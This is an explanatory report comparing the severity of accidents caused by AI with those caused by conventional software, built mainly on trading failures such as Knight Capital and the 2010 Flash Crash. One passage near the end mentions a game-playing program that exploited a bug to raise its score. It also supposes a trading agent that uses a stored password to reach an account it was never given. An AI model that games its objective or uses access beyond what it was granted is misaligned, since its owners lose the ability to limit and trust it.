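# Are AI accidents more severe than accidents caused by bad conventional software?

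## What is being compared: severity, likelihood and two kinds of software

This report asks whether accidents caused by artificial intelligence (AI) are more severe, in money or lives lost, than accidents caused by badly written conventional software. Most programs are conventional, meaning that they follow rules people wrote, but a growing number are AI programs, which learn their behaviour from data. Much of the evidence comes from financial markets, where conventional trading programs have lost hundreds of millions of dollars in minutes and helped to crash markets.

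One view is that the harm from a software failure depends on what the software controls. A program with access to a large trading account can empty it whether a person wrote its rules or a training process produced them, so AI adds little to the severity of accidents. The opposing view is that people understand learned systems poorly and are therefore more likely to give them unsuitable tasks or powers.

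Someone could accept both claims, because what a program controls affects the size of a loss, while poor understanding of the program primarily affects how often losses happen. The claims conflict only if poor understanding also makes each loss larger. Finding out whether it does requires distinguishing several terms that people often use interchangeably.

### Accidents, likelihood and severity

An accident is an unintended event that causes loss. Safety engineers have long used the word in roughly this way. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, quote a 1995 definition by the engineer Nancy Leveson, for whom an accident is "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)" and leads to at least a specified level of loss. Under this definition, a firm that knows its programs fail now and then still suffers an accident when one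 does. Scott and Yampolskiy prefer a narrower usage, in which an accident is something nobody could reasonably have foreseen and a foreseeable failure counts as negligence. Leveson's definition suits a comparison of software better because it does not exclude a failure merely because better testing would have prevented it. The EU's 2004 railway safety directive, which Fraunhofer's *Accident* reproduces, similarly defines an accident as an unwanted or unintended event with harmful consequences, and neither definition depends on what kind of machine failed.

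The definition of an accident excludes deliberate attacks and near misses. Aviation calls near misses "incidents". *Defining an "AI Incident"*, from the AI Incident Database, gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. Work on AI failures is mostly about incidents, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of the term had emerged by July 2025. Its own working definition includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

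Likelihood is how often accidents happen for a given amount of use, such as a year of operation or a million orders. Severity is how large the loss is once an accident has happened. Multiplying them gives the expected harm:

expected harm = likelihood × severity

Suppose two trading programs each lose $100 million whenever they fail, and that one fails in 1% of years and the other in 3%. The expected harm is $1 million a year for the first program and $3 million a year for the second. Someone who added up the losses after a century would probably find that the second program had lost far more money, and might well call its accidents "worse", even though each accident was equally severe.

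Two programs can also have the same expected harm but differ in severity. A program that loses $1 million every year has the same expected harm as one that loses $100 million in 1% of years. A firm with $50 million in the bank can survive a $1 million loss, but a $100 million loss would bankrupt it. Severity should therefore be considered separately, because an argument that AI raises expected harm does not show that AI accidents are more severe.

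Severity has four parts. Exposure is the money, equipment or lives that a program's actions can reach, such as the balance of a trading account or the passengers in a vehicle. Duration is the time until someone stops the failure. A program that keeps sending wrong orders for an hour usually does more damage than one that a supervisor halts after a minute. Amplification is the growth of a loss because other people or programs react to the first failure, for instance by selling as the price falls. Reversibility is whether the loss can be undone, as it can when an exchange cancels mistaken trades but not when someone dies.

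A rough formula keeps the parts separate:

loss = exposure × share lost before someone stops the failure × amplification × share that nobody can reverse

Suppose a faulty program controls a $200 million account and loses 15% of it, or $30 million, in the quarter of an hour before staff switch it off. Other traders react to the falling price, and the total loss across the market grows by half, to $45 million. The exchange then cancels enough trades to recover a third, which leaves $30 million. If the staff had needed an hour and the program had lost 60% of the account, the same steps would have left $120 million. Real losses rarely grow so evenly, and the factors can affect one another (a longer failure gives other traders more time to react). Still, anyone who claims that AI makes accidents more severe has to show that it changes at least one of these factors, not just that the program learned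 its behaviour.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

Conventional software follows rules that people wrote. A simple trading program might contain an instruction to sell a share if its price drops 5% below what the owner paid. If the programmer mistakenly typed 50 instead of 5, another programmer can read the line and find the error.

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. The usual example is a neural network, a large set of numbers that a training procedure gradually adjusts until the network's outputs fit the examples. An engineer could train one on ten years of share prices to estimate the chance that a price will rise in the next minute. Nobody wrote the rule that the network ends up following, and reading the numbers does not reveal it the way reading a line of code does. Much larger systems present the same difficulty. *International AI Safety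 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly). The view that people understand learned systems poorly starts from facts like these.

An AI agent is a learned system that chooses and carries out a series of actions by itself. A fund manager might tell an agent to sell half of a shareholding by Friday without pushing the price down. The agent would read the news, decide when to sell, place the orders and change its plan when the market moved. The price-predicting network only produces a number, which a person or another program has to act on.

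The line between written and learned software is less clear in practice. *Recital 12* of the EU's AI Act draws a similar line, excluding systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" from the definition of AI and treating the capability to infer as a key characteristic. In its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission concedes that an exhaustive list of AI systems is impossible. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the guidelines still count as AI some systems that reason from predefined rules and facts and learn nothing from data. Lawyers writing in Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) complained that the examples lack an obvious logic and widen a contradiction already in the recital.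 The simpler line is more useful for comparing accidents. A program that reasons from rules people wrote is conventional software, whatever European law calls it, because people can read those rules.

Many systems contain both AI and conventional software, so it matters which part failed. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, does not count this as an AI harm, because the train's AI had no part in the crash. The framework does count the 2018 collision in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, because the car's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim late.

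*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) applies "misuse" to people who intentionally use AI to cause or facilitate harm, and Scott and Yampolskiy remark that the word implies deliberate agency. In the argument about poor understanding, "misuse" means mistaken use, where a well-meaning person gives a system a task or powers for which it is unfit. For example, a bank clerk who lets a chatbot approve payments, wrongly believing that it checks the account numbers, is making mistaken use of it, while a thief who tricks the same chatbot into paying out money is attacking it.

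### The replacement test

Existing records are too limited to compare the average loss from AI accidents with the average loss from conventional software accidents. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harms remain limited for the vast majority of AI risks. Hoffmann and Frase left measures of severity for future work when they published their framework. Even good averages would be misleading if companies gave AI larger or smaller accounts than they gave their older programs, because the averages would then reflect differences in exposure.

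The replacement test is a thought experiment that deals with this last problem. We imagine a hand-written program in place of the learned program that had the accident, and ask whether the loss would change. We keep everything around the program the same: the account and permissions, the people watching and their means of stopping it, the other traders, and the rules for cancelling trades. We also assume that the hand-written program fails, since severity concerns only what happens once an accident has begun. If the loss would be the same, AI added nothing to the severity of that accident. If it would be smaller, one of the four parts of severity should explain why. People could dispute whether everything else would stay the same after such a swap.

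To decide whether an event is an AI incident, editors of incident databases consider what would have happened without the AI system, not with another system in its place, as in the replacement test. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, and Hoffmann and Frase require a comparable link between the system and the harm. Suppose a neural network with a $100 million account misreads a price feed and loses everything. There would have been no loss without the network, so the event is an AI incident. But a hand-written program that misread the same feed might well have lost $100 million too. An accident can therefore be caused by AI without being evidence that AI makes accidents more severe.

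### How the Flash Crash became an AI failure

Real cases are easy to misclassify by type of software, and the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is an example. US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as *Incident 28* and names the trader Navinder Sarao, the fund company Waddell & Reed and Barclays Capital as having allegedly "developed and deployed an AI system".

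The program at the centre of the regulators' account of the flash crash followed a simple, fixed rule. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a large investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on a US share index, and used a program that sent orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program aimed to sell 900 in the next. A person could apply this rule with a calculator. Atherton and McGregor's current guide describes AI by capabilities such as prediction, perception and pattern recognition, and multiplying by 0.09 does not seem to require any of them.

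Other parts of the record are also doubtful. One annotator attached the label "regression", a statistical method, but commented that it is valid only if software suggested the prices automatically. An automatic classifier put the event under "Malicious Actors & Misuse" and marked it as intentional, presumably because US prosecutors accused Sarao of placing deceptive orders. His part in the crash is contested. Business Insider's *What actually caused 2010 "Flash Crash"* (2016) covers a study by three Californian academics who thought it unlikely that his orders could have caused it. Regardless of his role, the selling program was neither an attack nor a learned system.

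*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) makes the same classification. Its timeline of AI failures includes the entry "Complex AI stock trading software caused a trillion dollar flash crash". The timeline is meant to contain only failures of "intended intelligence", not ordinary accidents with software or industrial robots, though the paper concedes that on the most extreme reading any program with an "if statement" is a narrow form of AI. The entry matters because the paper predicts that AI failures will become more frequent and more severe as AI becomes more capable, and no other entry in the timeline gives a sum of money that would show how large the financial losses from AI had been.

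Scott and Yampolskiy also classed the 2010 Flash Crash as an AI accident, though they admitted that some of their examples may be indistinguishable from failures of ordinary software. Later sources still link the crash to AI. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Driven Trading Linked to Market Crashes and Volatility on Wall Street* (2023), labelled as not an official view, also attributes the crash of October 1987 to AI-powered trading, by counting "early computer programs" as AI. *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025) begins its discussion of the risks of AI trading with the Flash Crash.

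A broad definition of AI is reasonable for some purposes. Hoffmann and Frase point out that researchers who study the harms of algorithms in general may want to include rule-based systems in their data, provided they state how they separate AI from traditional digital technology. But a broad definition invalidates a comparison of severity, because it counts some of the largest losses from conventional software as AI losses and so makes AI accidents look more severe.

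A definition of accidents can also be too narrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential list of research problems, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems when people choose a bad objective, are careless about the learning process or make other implementation errors. This suits a paper about machine learning, but as a general definition it would exclude every accident caused by conventional software and leave nothing to compare. The paper does not take that view, and says that the underlying issue "arises in almost any engineering discipline". It also notes that a system which only makes recommendations has relatively limited potential to cause harm, while one with direct control, such as a machine running an industrial process, can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or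 oversee. The paper gives this as a reason to worry about increasingly autonomous AI, but a hand-programmed controller can have just as much direct control over an industrial process.

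## How conventional trading software has caused large losses

For decades, brokers and fund managers have given conventional programs direct control over large sums. Regulators have investigated some of the worst failures in enough detail to show how much exposure, duration, amplification and reversibility each contributed to the loss.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, a program called SMARS lost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, and SMARS was the router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

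The old code, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded for a customer and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight left the code on its servers after 2003. Two years later, programmers moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If restarted, Power Peg would now keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

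In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. The programmers meant to delete the old Power Peg code and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which code runs. From 27 July technicians copied the new code in stages to Knight's eight servers, but one technician missed the last server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had the Power Peg code.

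From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag started Power Peg.

In about 45 minutes, the faulty code in SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. Staff searched for the cause while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made matters worse because the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

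By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion more. The eventual loss was about 7% of those combined positions, an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved more than $400 million. The first five minutes may well have cost less than $51 million, because the mistaken repair activated the faulty code on more servers partway through. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

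Knight had no effective cap on its exposure. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. The main monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, so the person watching had to know them already. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, which helps to explain why the faulty trading lasted 45 minutes.

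Amplification mattered less. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in them, but the SEC found that this gave some other traders better prices and others worse ones. Other traders therefore gained much of what Knight lost. Knight could reverse little of the loss, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by 30% or more.

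### The Flash Crash, 2010

Most of the damage in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 came from other traders' reactions to one large sale. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) includes the executive summary of a joint report on the day's events by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m., buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 the fund company's program began selling the 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold them all in 20 minutes, without taking price or time into account. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale at least as large by combining manual orders with several programs that did take price and time into account, and the first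 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. They also traded heavily among themselves, and the selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. If high-frequency traders trade the same 5,000 contracts among themselves twice, for example, they add 10,000 contracts to the volume without bringing in any new investors, yet a program set to sell 9% of volume would try to sell 900 more. The rule was supposed to keep the sale in proportion to the market's capacity, but it tracked trading volume, which no longer reflected that capacity.

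The price of E-mini futures fell by about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too. High-frequency traders then traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the futures price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

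Prices could collapse like this without high-frequency traders behaving unusually. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined transactions by more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders and found that the relation between these accounts' trading and price movements did not change as prices collapsed. Over the four days, the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Even together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000, or 8% of what the fund company wanted to sell, so these firms were not going to absorb the sale even if they kept trading as usual.

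At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. It triggers when a cascade of automatic sell orders would push the price beyond a preset range, which for the E-mini was six index points. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place, and an auction then sets the price at which trading resumes (Kirilenko et al.). The E-mini price steadied and began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back. It had an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it.

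Many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stood ready to buy used programs that paused automatically after sudden price moves. Staff then had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Some firms withdrew altogether. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together they removed the buyers. Some orders could be matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at, so shares changed hands for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000.

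Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Other trades stood, so someone who had sold shares at 55% below the 2:40 price did not get them back.

Amplification accounts for most of the difference between the fund company's possible loss and the fall in the market. If the company had received 5% too little for every contract, it would have lost about $200 million. The value of US shares fell by hundreds of billions of dollars, most of which returned within the half hour. The "trillion dollar" crash in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's timeline of AI failures is this kind of temporary fall in market value, so it is not comparable to the $460 million that Knight actually lost.

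### What caused the Flash Crash

The joint report describes the selling program as playing a leading part, and some of the report's figures support that view. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without them, the two sides would have nearly balanced, although some of the buyers presumably bought only because prices had fallen.

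Other figures in the report suggest that the program did not do the damage by itself. The program sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts after the pause, at more than twice its earlier rate, while prices were rising quickly. The same rule that had helped crash the market at 2:45 did no visible harm a few minutes later, once buyers had returned.

Bart Chilton, one of the CFTC's commissioners, took the report to mean that there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (2010), he described worried sellers already struggling to find buyers before the large sale began. An early version of the study of trading accounts, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The final version makes more cautious claims about causes, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other.

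Researchers also disagree about how the program traded. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market data company Nanex argued that the program never placed orders to sell immediately at the best available price. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that about half came from such orders. They suggested that the usual link between the futures and the matching share fund may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that trading was already abnormal hours before the crash.

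The dispute over Navinder Sarao matters most for a study of accidents because, if his deceptive orders contributed to the fall, part of the damage was not accidental. US prosecutors brought 22 criminal counts against him in 2015, according to Encyclopedia.pub, an online reference work. But in all the competing explanations, a shortage of buyers greatly enlarged the initial fall.

### Portfolio insurance, 1987

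During the crash of October 1987, which involved no comparable malfunction, many large funds were using portfolio insurance. This was a formula for selling as prices fell so that a fund's total value would stay above a chosen floor. In one simple version, a fund keeps five times the difference between its value and the floor in shares, so a fund worth $100 million with a floor of $90 million holds $50 million in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund loses $5 million and has $45 million of shares left. But its value is now only $5 million above the floor, so the formula allows only $25 million in shares, and the fund has to sell $20 million of shares into a falling market.

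One fund can sell as prices fall without affecting them much, but by 1987 portfolio insurance covered an estimated $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. On 19 October, the funds using it sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, according to the presidential task force that investigated the crash. Their sales lowered prices, and under the same formulas, lower prices required more sales. The Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% that day.

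Exposure and amplification were both very large, and the selling continued through the whole trading day because US share markets had no rule for halting it. The Dow took nearly two years to return to its earlier peak, whereas in 2010 prices recovered within half an hour. Experiments with simulated traders, discussed later, address whether programs that learn would sell together in the same way.

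Economists still disagree about how much of the fall the formula caused. Share prices fell steeply around the world that month, including in countries where few funds used portfolio insurance. The economist Richard Roll compared national markets and found that a market's usual sensitivity to worldwide price movements predicted its fall much better than the way it organised trading did. His result suggests that the US would have suffered a serious fall anyway, but the formula may still have made it deeper or faster.

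### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's mistaken order of 2 May 2022 could have been far larger than any of these sales. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion, more than 7,000 times as much. Only $1.4 billion of it was sold. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which fined the bank £33.9 million, describes how the rest was stopped.

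The order produced 711 warnings, of which 65 were "hard" blocks that a trader could not override and the rest were "soft" warnings that a trader could. The pop-up window showed only 18 lines at a time and let the trader dismiss the soft warnings without scrolling through them. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which imposed a separate fine of £27.8 million, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket and let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. (The Prudential Regulation Authority puts the second figure at $196 billion.) The algorithm, a conventional execution tool, spread sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1% of what it received when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it.

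Nobody else had intervened. One monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team responsible for another set of alerts was on leave, and its stand-ins did not react to 284 warnings about individual orders that were too large. The bank's New York desk had a hard block on a basket's total value that would have stopped the order at once, but the London desk did not.

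The hard blocks reduced the bank's exposure by more than half, and the slow pace of selling had an even larger effect. If each dollar of mistaken sales had cost the bank five cents, selling $1.4 billion would have cost $70 million, while selling the whole $189 billion would have cost more than $9 billion. The actual sales coincided with a marked but brief movement in several European share indices. The software carried out a human mistake, and the harm depended on how much of the mistaken order the surrounding controls allowed through.

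### Limits on trading losses

These crashes led to several kinds of limit, which act on different parts of severity.

The US introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988 in response to the 1987 crash. They halt trading in all shares when a broad index falls by a set percentage. The Flash Crash did not trigger them because the fall stopped just short of the 10% threshold then in force. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7%, at which trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers a second halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

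A trading halt mainly limits how much an initial price fall grows, by giving buyers time to return and staff time to check their systems. It does not repair the faulty program, which can resume trading when the market reopens. Halts can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before prices reach the threshold that triggers one. Chinese regulators suspended their new circuit breaker in January 2016 after four trading days, during which it had closed the market early twice.

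In 2010, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a trial rule that paused trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013, they replaced it with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a stock's recent average price. With a 5% band, a stock that has averaged $100 over the past five minutes cannot trade below $95, so a sell order cannot execute against a stub quote of one penny. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses.

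Price bands limit amplification and leave fewer trades to cancel. They are less useful against a fault that moves a price gradually, because the band moves with the average price. They also failed to prevent disruption on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held. Encyclopedia.pub describes the rules introduced after the Flash Crash as inadequate to protect investors that day.

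The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if their price, size or duplication of earlier orders suggests a mistake. The rule limits exposure before a trade takes place, but only if brokers follow it. It was already in force when Knight's router failed, and Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight and described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

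Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute. At that pace, a firm-wide limit of $100 million, connected to the router, would have stopped new orders after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same 7% on what it held, the accident would have cost about $7 million.

Rules for cancelling trades affect how easily losses can be reversed, but they can also affect how much a crash is amplified. Some firms told the joint report's investigators that they had been less willing to trade because they were unsure which trades the exchanges would cancel. If a firm buys during a crash and sells straight away, an exchange may cancel the purchase but not the sale. The SEC approved more objective standards for cancelling trades in September 2010 and soon afterwards banned stub quotes, as CME Group had urged.

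### Severe cases and ordinary ones

In each of these cases, the size of the damage depended heavily on how large the orders were, how long they continued and how other traders reacted. The next section is about whether the same would hold for learned systems.

The four cases are well known because they were severe, so they are poor evidence of how large conventional accidents usually are. Knight and Citigroup also had smaller failures. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out prices based on it when the market opened on Monday. The SEC put the loss at nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth of Knight's loss ten months later. In May 2018, an exchange rejected a Citigroup purchase and an offsetting sale because the orders were too large, and staff resubmitted part of the purchase without the sale. The Prudential Regulation Authority recorded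 a loss of $2.7 million. Both accidents are on public record only because regulators were investigating the larger ones that followed.

If a firm had 99 accidents that cost $1 million each and one that cost $460 million, its average loss would be about $5.6 million. An outsider who heard only about the largest accident would estimate an average more than 80 times too high. Comparing one technology's worst accident with the other's typical accident, such as Knight's loss with that of a typical AI accident, would make the first technology look more dangerous than it is.

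## The argument that consequences, not the algorithm, set the severity

Suppose a learned program had been in the place of Knight's router or the fund company's selling program. People who think AI adds little to the severity of accidents would expect much the same losses. No single author makes the whole argument for this view, but several have defended parts of it. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

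1. Software causes harm only through what it controls.
2. The same wrong output in the same position does the same damage, whoever or whatever wrote the program.
3. The surrounding system determines how far the damage spreads.
4. The algorithm therefore adds little to severity, and limits on exposure protect against both kinds of software.

A program's output is whatever it sends out, such as an order to sell 900 contracts. Its position is its place in a larger system, including the account it trades with, the machine it steers and its permissions.

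### Harm through what software controls

Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose definition of an accident appeared earlier, has worked on software safety for nearly 40 years. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, she calls the idea that software itself can be unsafe a misconception. She writes that software "is an abstraction" and cannot catch fire or explode. It sends signals to something physical, such as a chemical plant, which does the damage. Leveson is writing about physical harm, but her point also applies to financial losses. Knight's router only sent messages, and the firm lost money because exchanges treated those messages as binding orders.

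Leveson gives the example of guidance software that was safe on the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused the same code on the Ariane 5, which picked up sideways speed faster, so a number in the program grew too large for the space set aside for it. The rocket veered off course and exploded.

In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2014) expected superintelligent machines to remain a distant prospect, but he was concerned that people were already giving automated systems a great deal of control. He wrote that a machine can do a lot of damage without being superintelligent "if it is sufficiently empowered" (reproduced in OODA Loop). His evidence was stock market flash crashes, in which minor bugs had cost hundreds of millions of dollars in minutes. He added that a bug in a grocery list matters much less than a bug that crashes a car.

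Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols and later became a Google executive, said in April 2016 that he worried less about AI in robots than about ordinary software in them. According to Nextgov's *Vint Cerf*, he joked that he avoided the massage chairs at Google's office because they ran on software and one might fold up with him in it. Part of his reasoning, that AI was too unsophisticated to take over from humans, is out of date. The rest does not depend on how capable AI is, because a device that acts by itself on faulty instructions can hurt anyone within reach.

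Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply the premise to AI. They write that, with the technology of the time, the harm an AI could do was limited by the power people had given it. To estimate that limit, they imagine that a hostile person has taken over the AI and wants to do as much damage as possible. For a robot vacuum cleaner, they estimate about $200 in damage, from toppling furniture or driving the robot down the stairs. They also base safeguards on potential harm, so welding robots have several layers of protection because they could badly injure a worker, even if the program controlling them is simple.

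It can be difficult to work out in advance how much a program controls. After Williams and Yampolskiy made their estimate for the vacuum cleaner, they learned that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. They also describe a program that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. If it fails, the plant might lose a day's work, but if the backup cooling fails too, it might lose its core, and if the containment also fails, millions of people might come to harm. This uncertainty makes it hard to set limits on exposure, but it is not specific to AI. The plant would be just as hard to assess if a hand-written program controlled the cooling.

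Some programs seem to control nothing and still cause harm, because people believe them. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) mentions a machine translation system that turned "good morning" into "attack them" and got an innocent man arrested. Williams and Yampolskiy would call this indirect control, since the program informs people who then act. Counting indirect control preserves the premise but makes a translation program's exposure much larger, because it then includes whatever police officers might do after reading a bad translation.

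A more serious objection is that a program might gain powers that nobody gave it. Williams and Yampolskiy limited their claim to the AI of 2021 and expected general AI, able to do most things people can, to be fundamentally different. They already knew of a game-playing program that had exploited a bug to raise its score instead of playing the game. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a future in which people and organisations keep most of the control over advanced AI, and controlling it makes up a growing share of human work. If that is right, harm will mostly stay within the powers that people grant. But if a trading agent found a stored password and used it to get into a second account, the limit its owner had set on the first account would not protect the second.

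### The same mistake, made by different programs

The claim that the same wrong output does the same damage fits Leveson's account of how accidents happen. A controller, which may be a person or a program, compares the state of a process with a goal and sends commands. It needs an accurate model of the process to choose the right command, and Leveson finds that most accidents caused by unsafe commands happen because the model is wrong. If a driver does not detect a pedestrian, the car does not brake in time, and at a given speed the pedestrian suffers the same injury whether the driver is a person or a program.

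She makes a related point using the example of a gun. Firing it in an empty desert hurts nobody, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall may kill people. The gun is equally reliable in both places and the action is the same, so the difference in harm comes entirely from the surroundings.

Critics can accept all this and reply that learned systems make different mistakes. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) call modern machine learning "profoundly fragile" and warn that even the most advanced tools can fail unpredictably and cripple the systems around them. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI and adds that training can make an unsafe output less likely but cannot rule it out.

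Williams and Yampolskiy give an older example of a new kind of mistake. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began to use adaptive controllers, which adjusted their own settings in response to data. Some of these worked well for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then became stable again. While a process ran smoothly, the data contained too little information for the controller to estimate its settings correctly, so the settings drifted. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller corrected itself. A fixed controller, such as a simple thermostat, could not fail this way because it does not adjust its own settings.

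But an unfamiliar mistake is not necessarily a large one, and conventional programs can surprise people too. Leveson cites an estimate that TCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, has 10⁴⁰ possible states, far more than anyone could test. Even complete testing would show only that a program meets its requirements. She found that virtually all software accidents came from unsafe requirements. None of the hundreds she had studied over 40 years came from a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe.

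AI accidents can have the same cause. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators, whom Dobbe quotes, found that the car's automated system was neither designed nor able to identify a truck crossing its path. This was a gap in the system's requirements. A hand-written program with the same gap would have left the car heading for the truck at the same speed.

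Fragility is a good reason to expect learned systems to fail more often, but a weaker reason to expect each failure to cost more.

### How the surroundings spread a failure

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of how failures spread. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and often cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, the parts have no slack between them, so a failure in one immediately affects the next. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will almost inevitably have a serious accident if it runs for long enough.

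As Bianchi and colleagues explain the theory, a university is complex but loosely coupled, because another professor can take over if one cannot teach. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly predictable ways. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so several trivial faults can combine into a disaster. The markets of May 2010 were also complex and tightly coupled, and arbitrageurs spread a fall in futures prices to share prices within minutes.

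Perrow's categories describe whole systems, which supports the premise that the surroundings determine how far damage spreads. But others have used his theory to argue that AI makes a difference. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, considers it plausible that many uses of AI are even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. AI systems are often opaque, so operators may not recognise a near miss and learn from it. They can also act too fast for a supervisor to stop an error before it spreads. Adding safeguards may not help, because each safeguard is another part that can fail unnoticed, and people who trust it may take more risks.

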